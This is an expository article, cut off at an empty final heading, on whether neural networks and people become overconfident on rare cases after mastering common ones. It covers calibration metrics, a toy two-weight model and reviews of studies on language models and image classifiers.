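# Overconfidence in learners that have mastered common cases but not rare ones

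## What the claim says and what would test it

A learner, whether a neural network or a person, meets some situations often in training (common cases) and others seldom or never (rare cases). It usually gets the common cases right well before the rare ones. Some people in flight training and machine learning suspect that success on common cases makes a learner overconfident on rare ones, meaning that its confidence exceeds its accuracy. They also suspect that this overconfidence is worst when the learner has mastered the common cases but not yet the rare ones. It matters most for rare hazards, which are rare cases where a wrong answer or action does serious harm.

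Language models, for example, match people on ordinary medical exams. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions that begin like exam questions and then break the usual pattern. One concerns a patient who has no brain and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. Medical texts often link anticoagulants with brain bleeds, but a patient without a brain cannot have one. OpenAI's GPT-4o still inferred from an abnormal brain-wave recording that such a patient might be bleeding inside the skull.

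To measure confidence, Kim and colleagues put each question to a model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and checked how far the answers agreed. The four best models got about half the questions right (five physicians averaged 66%), but each model's repeated answers agreed far more than its accuracy justified. The models date from 2024 and the questions were designed to trap them, so the result is weak evidence of how often such errors happen with real patients. It does show that models can do well on the usual pattern and make confident mistakes where that pattern fails, which is the combination at issue.

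### Confidence, calibration and the overconfidence gap

Confidence is the probability a learner gives to its answer being right. People can state it in words or as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a language model's confidence can be measured in several ways. Researchers can multiply the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, ask the model for a number, or look at behaviour such as hedging and refusing. The same model can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a finding about stated percentages may not hold for token probabilities.

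Behaviour is the hardest of these to turn into a number. In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded stretch of a Texas road at reduced speed, and the company recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). According to the recall documents, the software might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that could be impassable on faster roads. This behaviour is equally consistent with a system that gave a high probability to getting through and one that gave a low probability but had a bad rule for acting on it. Waymo's recall didn't include a probability, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

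Where there are numbers, the arithmetic is short. Let $c_i$ be the confidence on case $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a group $S$ of $n$ cases,

$$\text{conf}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}c_i,\qquad \text{acc}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}y_i,\qquad \text{gap}(S)=\text{conf}(S)-\text{acc}(S).$$

The last quantity is the overconfidence gap. A positive value means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

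Calibration asks for more than a gap of zero. A learner is calibrated if, at every level $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are right: 80% of those at 80%, 30% of those at 30%. The usual summary of departures from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a standard reference for it, sorts $N$ answers by confidence into $M$ equal-width bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ and averages the mismatch, weighting each bin by its size:

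$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Because ECE uses absolute values, an ECE above zero can mix overconfidence with underconfidence, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes. If half the answers are in a bin that is 10 points overconfident and half are in a bin that is 10 points underconfident, the ECE is 10 points but the signed overconfidence gap is zero. A claim about overconfidence needs the signed figure. Where risk matters, the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends maximum calibration error, the mismatch in the worst bin, because an average can hide a large error.

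None of these measures captures ranking, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Ranking is commonly scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A model can rank its answers very well and still be badly overconfident, because adding 20 points to every confidence widens the gap by 20 points without changing AUROC.

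### The gap claim, the rise claim and the peak claim

The claim that mastering common cases makes learners overconfident on rare ones can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The gap claim is that a learner's confidence exceeds its accuracy by more on rare cases than on common ones. Testing one learner once on both groups is enough to check this. If the gap on rare cases is equal or smaller, the claim is false for that learner. Poor accuracy on rare cases alone does not support the claim, because a learner that is right 15% of the time and gives 15% confidence has no gap.

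This is the easiest of the three claims to satisfy. The gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed one minus accuracy, so a learner that is 97% accurate on common cases can be overconfident by at most 3 points on them, while one that is 15% accurate on rare cases can be overconfident by up to 85. Any learner whose confidence varies too little from case to case will show this pattern, on hard common cases as well as rare ones. A test of whether rarity causes the gap should therefore compare rare cases with common cases of similar difficulty.

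A learner may also partly adjust its confidence for rare cases. *MoBayes* (2026), a study of diagnostic systems, sorted 49 diseases into three groups by prevalence and allowed the language model GPT-5.4, working alone as the doctor, to decline to diagnose. The model declined more often on the rare diseases, so its willingness to answer depended on something that correlates with rarity. It was still less accurate on the rare cases it diagnosed. The higher rate of declining is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a learner is equally sure of everything. It doesn't settle the claim about the gap between confidence and accuracy, because measuring that gap requires a confidence figure for each answer.

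The rise claim is that getting better at common cases makes confidence on rare cases rise faster than accuracy on them. Only this claim is causal. An ordinary training run cannot test it because practice on common cases and exposure to rare ones increase together, and either could be causing the change in confidence. For example, if 2% of the training cases are rare, a learner will have met about 200 rare cases after 10,000 cases and about 2,000 after 100,000.

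Separating them requires an experiment. Two copies of a learner start from the same point and train on the same 200 rare cases, but one also trains on 2,000 common cases and the other on 10,000. Longer training might raise confidence whatever the material, so the copy with fewer common cases also trains on unrelated material to make up the difference. The result supports the rise claim if the copy with more common cases has gained more confidence than accuracy on new rare cases, relative to the other copy. The claim fails for that learner if confidence has not changed, or if accuracy has kept pace because what the learner learned from common cases carries over.

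The peak claim is that the overconfidence gap on rare cases is largest at the intermediate stage of learning, when accuracy on common cases is near its final level but accuracy on rare cases is still far below its own, and that the gap shrinks afterwards. *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (Knecht, 2015) reports a hypothesis by Craig about private pilots that has the same shape. Testing the claim requires measurements before, during and after the intermediate stage. For a neural network, this means testing checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training, because a single test of the finished model can't show how the gap changed. The claim is false if the gap is widest at the start and then only narrows, or if it keeps growing to the end. The intermediate stage has to be identified from the accuracy figures, because the claim could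 not fail if the stage were defined as the point where the gap is widest.

Any of these claims can be true while others are false. Rare cases might have the larger gap throughout training, with no peak. A peak might appear because long training inflates confidence in general, rather than because of practice on common cases. The rise claim can also hold where the gap claim is false. If a learner goes from 30 points underconfident on rare cases to 10 points underconfident, its confidence has risen faster than its accuracy, and it has become better calibrated as a result.

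### Three kinds of rare case

"Rare" covers different situations too, and each body of research tends to measure just one of them.

Learners see some cases in training, such as an obscure historical figure or an uncommon disease, but too few times to learn them reliably. Counting the training examples would measure this kind of rarity directly, but researchers often use an indirect measure. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested language models on patient records grouped by how common each disease is in the population. Eight small models put the right disease first for about 40% of patients with the less rare diseases and for under 5% with the ultra-rare ones, where their stated confidence was far too high. But a disease's prevalence among patients can differ from its frequency in a model's training text, since doctors write a great deal about some very rare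 diseases. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, the difference in accuracy hardly shrank. They had too few matched pairs to rule out exposure as the cause, so the result is mainly a reason for caution about using prevalence to measure rarity in training.

Other cases never appear in training. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* describes an image classifier for emergency departments with three possible answers. Given an image of contact dermatitis or a drug eruption, which are outside its three categories, it will still choose one of the three. That answer is always wrong, so its accuracy on such images is zero and the overconfidence gap equals its confidence. The validation images included no such conditions, so how high that confidence would be is unknown. The peak claim means something different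 here, because more training of the same kind cannot raise accuracy on these images, and the gap can shrink only if confidence falls. Research on out-of-distribution detection, the flagging of inputs of a kind absent from the training data, deals with this sort of rarity.

A rare case can also look familiar, resembling hundreds of earlier ones except for a detail that changes the right answer. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 5,383 pairs of such cases. Each pair has a control case and a trap case that differ only in the evidence that decides between two diseases. Among pairs where the model diagnosed the control correctly, GPT-5 gave the trap the same diagnosis 52% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%.

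Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models become overconfident in their first impressions. Their experiment cannot show this, because it recorded each model's diagnosis but not its confidence. The models also had not mastered the control cases, which were difficult enough that GPT-5 got only 54% of them right. The pairs do show that a model can still give a common diagnosis after the evidence for it is removed. The diseases in these cases are not rare, but the combination of a familiar story and an unfamiliar ending is.

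### A worked example

An overall figure can hide a lot. For example, suppose 98% of the cases a learner faces are common and 2% are rare, and someone tests it at three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Common cases: accuracy, confidence | Rare cases: accuracy, confidence | Gap on common cases | Gap on rare cases | Gap on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 55%, 55% | 10%, 35% | 0 | 25 | 0.5 |
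| Middle | 97%, 96% | 15%, 85% | −1 | 70 | 0.4 |
| Late | 99%, 99% | 80%, 90% | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |

(Gaps are in percentage points.)

Of every 10,000 cases at the middle checkpoint, 200 are rare. The learner's confidence implies 170 right answers on these, but it gets 30, which is 140 fewer. On the 9,800 common cases, its confidence implies 9,408 right answers and it gets 9,506, which is 98 more. Overall, it gets 42 fewer right answers than its confidence implies, a gap of 0.42 points, because slight underconfidence on the common cases offsets most of the 70-point error on the rare ones. Someone tracking only the overall gap would have seen it shrink at every checkpoint, including the one where the gap on rare cases had nearly tripled.

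ECE does somewhat better. If every answer on common cases has 96% confidence and every answer on rare cases has 85%, ten equal bins keep the two groups apart. The ECE is then about 2.4 points, most of it from the rare cases, and the maximum calibration error is 70 points, the full gap on rare cases. But this depends on the learner giving its answers on rare cases a different confidence. If it instead gives every answer 95.36%, its overall accuracy, all the answers fall into one bin, where confidence matches accuracy exactly. The ECE and the maximum calibration error are then both zero, even though the gap on rare cases is 80 points.

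Real networks show a milder version of this. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found that image and language models with good overall calibration, some after a correction to their scores, were still overconfident on some groups of cases and underconfident on others. For the image classifier ConvNeXt, this variation was a larger source of error than miscalibration. Sorting answers by confidence does not reveal it, so a test has to separate the rare cases first and then compute the gap between confidence and accuracy for those cases alone.

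The made-up numbers satisfy the gap claim at all three checkpoints and fit the peak claim. Confidence on rare cases rises 50 points from early to middle while accuracy rises 5, and then confidence rises 5 points from middle to late while accuracy rises 65. The numbers don't test the rise claim, because the learner saw more common cases and more rare cases between checkpoints, and the table would look the same whichever had raised its confidence.

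### Grouping cases by how they turned out

Separating the rare cases sounds easy, and there is a way of doing it that convicts any learner at all.

Suppose one in 100 situations conceals a hazard, and nothing observable beforehand distinguishes it from the other 99. A forecaster who says "99% safe" every time is perfectly calibrated, and no one with the same information could do better. Yet in the situations that turned out to be hazards, the forecaster was 99% sure of safety and wrong every time, a gap of 99 points. In the safe situations, confidence was 99% and accuracy was 100%, a gap of −1 point. Weighted by frequency, the two gaps cancel exactly, so the apparent overconfidence comes entirely from sorting the situations by outcome.

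Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated the effect by simulation. They drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve and compared an ideal forecaster, who knew everything knowable in advance, with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over roughly the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with the ideal forecaster's 1.35. A forecaster who knows that people will check forecasts only after disasters therefore does best by always predicting disaster.

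*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) shows which ways of choosing cases are fair. Suppose we choose a set of days and compare a weather forecaster's average probability of rain on those days with the proportion on which it rained. The rule for choosing days can be arbitrary (only Tuesdays, only days after rain, only days with a forecast near 30%), provided it uses only information known when the forecast was made. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent must expect the difference between the average probability and the proportion to vanish in the long run on every such set. The theorem fails if the choice can depend on whether it rained, since one could then choose only the dry days.

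*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the value predicted. This is safe, but alone it doesn't detect the learner who gives 95.36% to everything. For rare cases, the groups must be based on something else known beforehand, such as how often the learner had met that kind of question. For example, we can tell that an author is obscure before anyone answers a question about them.

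Jiang and colleagues took their prevalence classes from an existing catalogue, so nobody could have tuned the classes to the results. But a patient's confirmed diagnosis determines their class, and the diagnosis is what the model has to predict. When the findings fit both a common and a rare disease, a doctor who is perfectly calibrated across all clinic patients will favour the common one, and will look badly overconfident on the patients who had the rare one. This could explain some of the overconfidence that Jiang and colleagues report. It is hard to say how much, because their records cover inherited diseases and leave out the everyday complaints, where such a doctor's underconfidence would offset the overconfidence on rare diseases. The prevalence groups in *MoBayes* have the same weakness. Grouping patients by how unusual their combination of findings is would avoid it.

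The pairs in *MedEinst* mostly avoid the problem because the case descriptions contain the deciding evidence. Without that evidence, a wrong answer would be bad luck, however rare the outcome. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and passed 96%.

A grouping can also depend on the results less directly. *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course* (2026) compared the tasks students said they had mastered with what they could do in an oral examination. All 208 overestimates fell on the last nine of 60 tasks, which were the hardest. The researchers divided the tasks at the point where the errors began, and they warn against treating that point as a threshold set in advance. The order of the tasks did not depend on where they were divided, and a test using position alone still found a clear association between a task's position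 and overestimation.

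## How training raises confidence before rare cases are learned

A neural network learns by gradient descent. It makes a prediction for each training case, a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the right answers, and every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. Because the loss is an average, a pattern present in half the cases has fifty times as much influence on each step as one present in 1% of them, so the network usually learns frequent patterns first. Under some conditions, this imbalance also makes the network confidently wrong on rare cases for a while.

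### Why frequent patterns come first

The arithmetic is simplest when each pattern has a weight to itself. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, consider a toy problem in which $w_k$ is the distance of pattern $k$'s weight from its best value, $\pi_k$ is the share of the data with that pattern, and $\alpha$ is the step size. With a loss of $\tfrac12 w_k^2$ for each pattern, the distance left after $t$ steps is

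$$w_k^{(t)}=(1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}.$$

With a step size of 1, a pattern present in half the cases has 0.1% of its original distance left after ten steps, while a pattern present in 1% of cases has 90% left. Much larger steps would not solve this, because the weights for frequent patterns would overshoot.

Kunstner and colleagues found the same lag in real networks. They trained the language model GPT-2 Small and divided the words of its training text into groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups. They then added roughly 10,000 new classes, with five images each, to a set of handwritten digits that had about 5,000 images of each digit. Gradient descent learned the digits but made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data.

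The size of the lag depends on the training method. Developers usually train language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient. Adam made progress on all the frequency groups. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer method, learns rare associations better than Adam does. The lag also depends on the data. Kunstner and colleagues point out that if training examples have almost nothing in common, the network learns each one independently and doesn't learn frequent classes first. Their experiments tracked loss on the training data, so they support the premise that networks learn common cases first but don't test any of the three claims about confidence.

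Frequency isn't the only thing that determines the order in which models learn tasks. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the training of language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). For each model, they noted when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold, and compared the resulting orders. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. The models learned to copy text first and to do multistep arithmetic late. Tasks that combined two skills, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, mostly came after the separate skills.

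The order in which models learned the tasks was much less consistent when Liu and colleagues defined success relative to each model's own best score. Their tasks differ in difficulty and structure, and they did not measure how often each kind of task occurs in the training text. The result suggests that researchers could predict roughly when a model will have some skills and still lack others, which would help them choose checkpoints to test. It does not show how confident the models were on tasks they could not yet do.

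### A model with two weights

A network makes confident errors on rare cases only if those cases partly resemble common ones. Without that resemblance, a network that was slow to learn the rare pattern would be unsure. A model with two weights is enough to show the effect.

Suppose all inputs share a feature with weight $w$, and one input in 100 also has a marker with weight $u$. The right answer is "yes" for ordinary inputs and "no" for marked ones. The model gives "yes" a probability of $s(w)$ on an ordinary input and $s(w+u)$ on a marked one, where $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function.

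The standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. With this loss, each case pushes on its weights with a force equal to the probability the model gives to the *wrong* answer. That is $s(-w)$ for an ordinary input, which pushes $w$ up, and $s(w+u)$ for a marked one, which pushes both weights down. Averaged over the data, with a step size of 1, each step makes the changes

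$$\Delta w = 0.99\,s(-w)-0.01\,s(w+u),\qquad \Delta u=-0.01\,s(w+u).$$

Both weights start at zero, so the model starts at 50% on everything. The first step raises $w$ by 0.49 and lowers $u$ by 0.005, a ratio of 98 to 1. Running the equations forward gives these values:

| Step | $w$ | $u$ | Probability of "yes" on ordinary inputs (right) | Probability of "yes" on marked inputs (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
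| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 90% | 89% |
| 70 | 3.9 | −0.6 | 98% | 96% |
| 200 | 4.5 | −1.9 | 99% | 93% |
| 400 | 4.7 | −3.6 | 99% | 76% |
| 630 | 5.0 | −5.0 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | −6.4 | 99.6% | 29% |

After ten steps the model is nearly as sure of "yes" on marked inputs as on ordinary ones, because it has hardly begun to use the marker. Its confidence in this wrong answer peaks near step 70. By then it gives only 2% to the wrong answer on ordinary inputs, so they change the model little, and the small but persistent effect of the marked inputs balances theirs. After that the marked inputs have the larger effect, and confidence in the wrong answer slowly falls. The model still gets marked inputs wrong until about step 630. By step 1,000 it answers them correctly with 71% confidence.

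Until step 630, the model gets every marked input wrong, so its overconfidence gap on those inputs equals its confidence and peaks at 96 points. On ordinary inputs, it is always right and slightly underconfident. The gap on marked inputs starts to shrink long before accuracy improves, with confidence in the wrong answer falling from 96% to 50% while accuracy is still zero. If one input in 1,000 is marked instead of one in 100, confidence peaks above 99%, about ten times later.

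In this model, practice on common cases causes the overconfidence on rare ones, as removing the ordinary inputs shows. If the marked inputs remain, with the same influence on each step, both weights fall from the start. After 70 steps the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 36%, compared with 96% when it also practises on ordinary inputs.

That result depends heavily on the assumptions. The marked inputs contain the shared feature but need the opposite answer from ordinary inputs, which is the worst arrangement. If they needed the same answer, training on ordinary inputs would make the model both confident and correct on them. If they lacked the shared feature, confidence in the wrong answer would never rise. The setup also has a perfectly reliable marker and uses all the data at each step, whereas real training uses small random batches.

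The training method matters just as much. Kunstner and colleagues use sign descent as a simplified stand-in for Adam. It moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only for direction. With sign descent, $w$ rises exactly as fast as $u$ falls, so $w+u$ stays at zero and the model stays at 50% on marked inputs. Once $w$ stops growing, $u$ keeps falling and the model starts to get the marked inputs right, without a period of confident error. Adam does not behave exactly like this, but the example shows that learning common cases first does not inevitably lead to confident error.

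This analysis also assumes that the model's input includes the marker. Without it, training can adjust only $w$, and it stops changing $w$ when $0.99\,s(-w)=0.01\,s(w)$, at which point the model assigns 99% probability to "yes" on every input. More training won't lower its confidence on the rare inputs, but information that distinguishes them might, such as a reading from a better sensor or a patient's answer to an extra question.

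### Confidence after training errors reach zero

A network's confidence can keep rising after it gets every training case right. The standard loss is zero only when the network gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1, which no finite weights can achieve. Scaling up all the weights therefore lowers the loss further on cases the network already gets right.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens for a linear model trained on data that it can classify perfectly. The weights after $t$ steps are

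$$\mathbf{w}(t)=\hat{\mathbf{w}}\log t+\boldsymbol{\rho}(t),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is a fixed direction and $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ grows much more slowly than the first term, if it grows at all. The fixed direction is the one that separates the two classes with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance between the dividing line and the nearest training case. As training goes on, the line settles into place and the weights grow without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of time. Confidence approaches 100% on almost every input, including new inputs on the wrong side of the line.

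Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with an image network trained for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 2,000 and pass 4,000 the network made no training errors, yet the size of the weights in its last layer still grew from 25.9 to 27.5. From pass 50 to pass 4,000, loss on validation images (images kept out of training) rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They attribute the rising loss to the network's growing confidence on the images it still got wrong, and warn against taking the rise as a sign that the network had got worse.

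Growing margins can improve or worsen calibration. If a network is right 90% of the time but only 80% confident, scaling up its weights first brings its confidence closer to its accuracy, and only further scaling makes it overconfident. The overconfidence gap also can't exceed the error rate, which was falling in this experiment. In the two-weight model, the growth of the weights after step 630 makes the model properly confident on marked inputs.

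If the network learns a rule that works for new rare cases, growing margins make it confident and correct on them. If it never learns one, or only memorises the rare examples it was shown, growing margins push the gap between its confidence and accuracy on new rare cases towards the maximum and keep it there. That would fit the gap claim but not the peak claim.

### Invented biographies and unseen people

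Researchers can also watch this happen with facts, instead of a single yes-or-no question, by training language models. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. The researchers wrote 25 sentence patterns for each attribute, used 20 of them in training for a given person and kept five for testing. A model that completed a test sentence correctly had therefore learned the fact and not just memorised a sentence. Most of the models had 44 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the usual run had 64,000 people and 16,000 training steps.

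A person's university can't be worked out from their name, so a model that has learned nothing about the person does best by spreading its probability over all the universities in proportion to how common each one is. The resulting loss is the baseline. A model's loss is lower than this for people it has learned something about, and higher if it makes confident guesses about people it has learned nothing about. With 200 equally likely universities, for example, spreading the probability evenly gives an average loss of 5.3, while putting 90% on one university picked at random and dividing the rest evenly gives about 7.6.

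The models learned in three phases. In the first, very short phase, they picked up general statistics, such as which words are names of universities. In the second, loss stayed at the baseline, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. In the third, they began to attach particular attributes to particular people. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and with a different architecture.

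The models changed during the plateau even though their performance didn't. At several points in one model's training, Zucchet and colleagues saved its attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it uses for each prediction. They then trained a new model from scratch with those patterns imposed on it. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. This suggests that the model spends the plateau building a route from a person's name to the place where it predicts an attribute, and can store facts efficiently only once that route exists.

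The researchers tested the model throughout training on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, its loss on these unseen people was at the baseline, as it should be. Shortly after the plateau, as the model began to learn about the people in its training data, it became overconfident about the unseen people. Its loss on them rose above the baseline, which means it was confidently assigning them wrong attributes. It was still less confident about them than about people in the training data, with a lower average probability for its most likely answer and more spread-out probabilities. Its confidence therefore carried some information about whether a person was in the training data, but not enough to prevent overconfidence.

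These results support the gap claim for cases that never appear in training. The model's accuracy on strangers can be no better than chance, so any confidence above that is unjustified, while its confidence about people in its training data was largely justified. The results are also suggestive evidence for the rise claim. The model never trained on strangers, so exposure to them could not have raised its confidence. Training time also does not seem to be the whole explanation, because confidence about strangers stayed at an appropriate level throughout the plateau. But no comparison model was trained for as long without learning facts, so the evidence rests on timing. The results do not support the peak claim, because accuracy on strangers could not improve and the researchers do not describe a later fall in confidence.

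In that experiment, everyone appeared equally often in the training data. To test the effect of unequal frequencies, Zucchet and colleagues made the $i$-th person appear with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha=0$ gives everyone equal frequency and larger values favour a few people more strongly. Some inequality shortened the plateau, most of all when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8. After the plateau, however, the people who appeared least often slowed learning about the population as a whole. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally gave the best results.

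Practice on a few frequently seen people gave the model a mechanism it could then use for everyone else, so mastering common cases helped it learn rare ones later. This complicates the claim that training raises confidence before rare cases are learned, but the reported results do not show whether confidence or accuracy on rarely seen people rises faster during this process.

Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on data about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom ("celebrities") appeared eight times as often as the rest. After 16,000 steps, the model named the celebrities' attributes confidently and correctly, and got about 50% right for everyone else. This closely matches the intermediate stage, in which a learner has mastered common cases but not rare ones. But the researchers used the run to study further training and report no confidence figure for the non-celebrities, so the gap between the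 model's confidence and accuracy on them is unknown.

Further training on the 120,000 non-celebrities raised accuracy on them to nearly 70% without a sudden loss of what the model already knew. When trained on complete strangers, the model lost much of its knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps and was slow to learn about the new ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's confident wrong guesses, which it has to unlearn. If the same holds in larger models, showing a model a rare case a few times early on takes less training than correcting it later. Real training text is far less tidy than these biographies, with errors that depend on how well known a subject is and on what else has been written about it.

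### Calibration error over a training run

Several studies from 2026 measured calibration error repeatedly during training. The curves differ in shape, and those that show the predicted peak sometimes have a different cause from the one proposed.

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained a small network to classify photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. They tracked expected calibration error (ECE) and sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves upwards when the weights move away from their current values. On the training images, both started low, rose, peaked at about the same time and then declined. For plain gradient descent, the correlation between them was 0.83.

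Their explanation again involves margins. For one image, let $m$ be the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class, and let $Q$ be the average of $e^{-m}$ over the training images. $Q$ is large when many images have small or negative margins. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, then with $K$ classes

$$\frac{Q}{K}\le \text{ECE}\le (K-1)\,Q,$$

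and $Q$ also limits how sharp the loss can be, provided that changes in the weights have a bounded effect on the scores. As margins grow, both must shrink.

This rise and fall resembles the peak claim, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. When accuracy on the training images is 100%, confidence cannot exceed it, so any remaining error is underconfidence. The last part of the decline therefore shows underconfidence shrinking on images the network already classifies correctly. On images kept out of training, calibration error sometimes worsened as training continued. Muon produced the starkest case, with almost no calibration error on the training images but severe overconfidence on new ones. The method that best helps language models learn rare associations may therefore still leave a network overconfident about its remaining mistakes, although the two findings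 come from very different networks.

Underconfidence can also produce a peak in calibration error. Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network revises its probabilities over several steps and receives a reward whenever it increases the probability of the right class. Its calibration error rose above 0.6 early in training, which is very high, because its accuracy improved quickly while the training method limited how far its probabilities could move at a time. The network was therefore right much more often than its confidence implied. Calibration error then fell as confidence caught up with accuracy.

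By contrast, an ordinary classifier in the same study reached nearly its maximum confidence within tens of passes through the data, and its calibration was best early on, then worsened. The comparison shows that a network can master common cases without becoming overconfident, and that the training objective and the size of the permitted changes affect whether it is overconfident or underconfident. The study did not split either classifier's results by rarity, so they bear on the peak claim only indirectly, by showing that a peak in unsigned error may be a peak in underconfidence.

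*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the gap shrinking again. The study followed two image classifiers, and a language model, Llama3-8B, as it was fine-tuned (trained further) on science questions. In all three, calibration error on validation data reached its minimum fairly early and then grew, while accuracy improved only slightly. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, calibration error was high after 40 passes through the training data, lowest after 60, and higher again after 200, when accuracy was highest.

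Xie and colleagues also divided the CIFAR-10 images by how confident the network was at the stage when it was well calibrated. With further training, the network stayed confident about the images it was already sure of and grew steadily more confident about the rest, until its average confidence was nearly the same for both groups. If rare cases are among those a network is unsure about early on, its overconfidence on them could keep growing until training ends. But CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, and a network can be unsure about an image because it is blurred or ambiguous rather than rare. Some of the rise in confidence is also justified if accuracy on the uncertain images improved. The result counts against the idea that calibration generally improves once a network has finished learning, but it does not settle whether overconfidence on rare cases peaks and then falls.

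Those classifiers went through the same images many times. In pretraining, their main phase of training, language models mostly learn to predict the next word of a vast body of text, so there is less reason to expect their calibration to deteriorate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory that predicts calibrated confidence in the meaning of a model's answers after standard pretraining. The prediction does not extend to models that then go through reinforcement learning, which may break the calibration. If the theory is right, more pretraining does not make a model more overconfident on average, but the model could still be overconfident on rare subjects.

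*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compares checkpoints from the pretraining of three language models to find differences that an average hides. It selects trivia questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another checkpoint of the same model answered wrongly. Such questions are close to the intermediate stage. Models tend to learn common facts early and keep them, and never learn the most obscure ones, so the answers that change are mostly about facts in between.

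One measure of confidence was the total probability a model gave to equivalent versions of its answer. For the model Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.886 overall, but only 0.760 on questions where checkpoints disagreed. A confidence estimator that the researchers trained on the later checkpoints reached 0.825 on those questions. The model's ordinary confidence therefore partly reflected how hard a question was in general, not only whether the model knew the answer at that point in its training. Because AUROC measures ranking, the drop to 0.760 could come from overconfidence on facts the model had not yet learned, underconfidence on facts it had just learned, or both.

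## Language models and facts they seldom saw

A language model that hasn't learned a fact will usually still give an answer. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey by three Google researchers, explains that when a fact is rare, a model can often lower its training loss by predicting whatever usually follows similar words. For example, it may describe a person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant, because most people there were.

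Such a guess is not necessarily overconfident. If 80% of the people a model is asked about were peasants, and it answers "peasant" every time with 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. It becomes overconfident if a question contains a detail that should change the answer and the model gives that detail too little weight. It then answers as if it had been asked the more common question, with the confidence that would be justified for that question.

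*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) analyses this by splitting prompts into shared words and distinctive words. A model that ignores the distinctive words gives the rare prompt the same answer as the common one, as the two-weight model in the previous section did before it learned to use its marker.

In the study's experiments, the share of wrong answers rose linearly with the logarithm of the frequent fact's relative popularity, so each tenfold increase in that popularity added about the same number of percentage points. Larger models made more of these errors. The results support the idea that frequent facts displace rare ones, but they concern error rates, so they don't show whether confidence also carries over from frequent facts to rare ones.

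### Popular wrong answers

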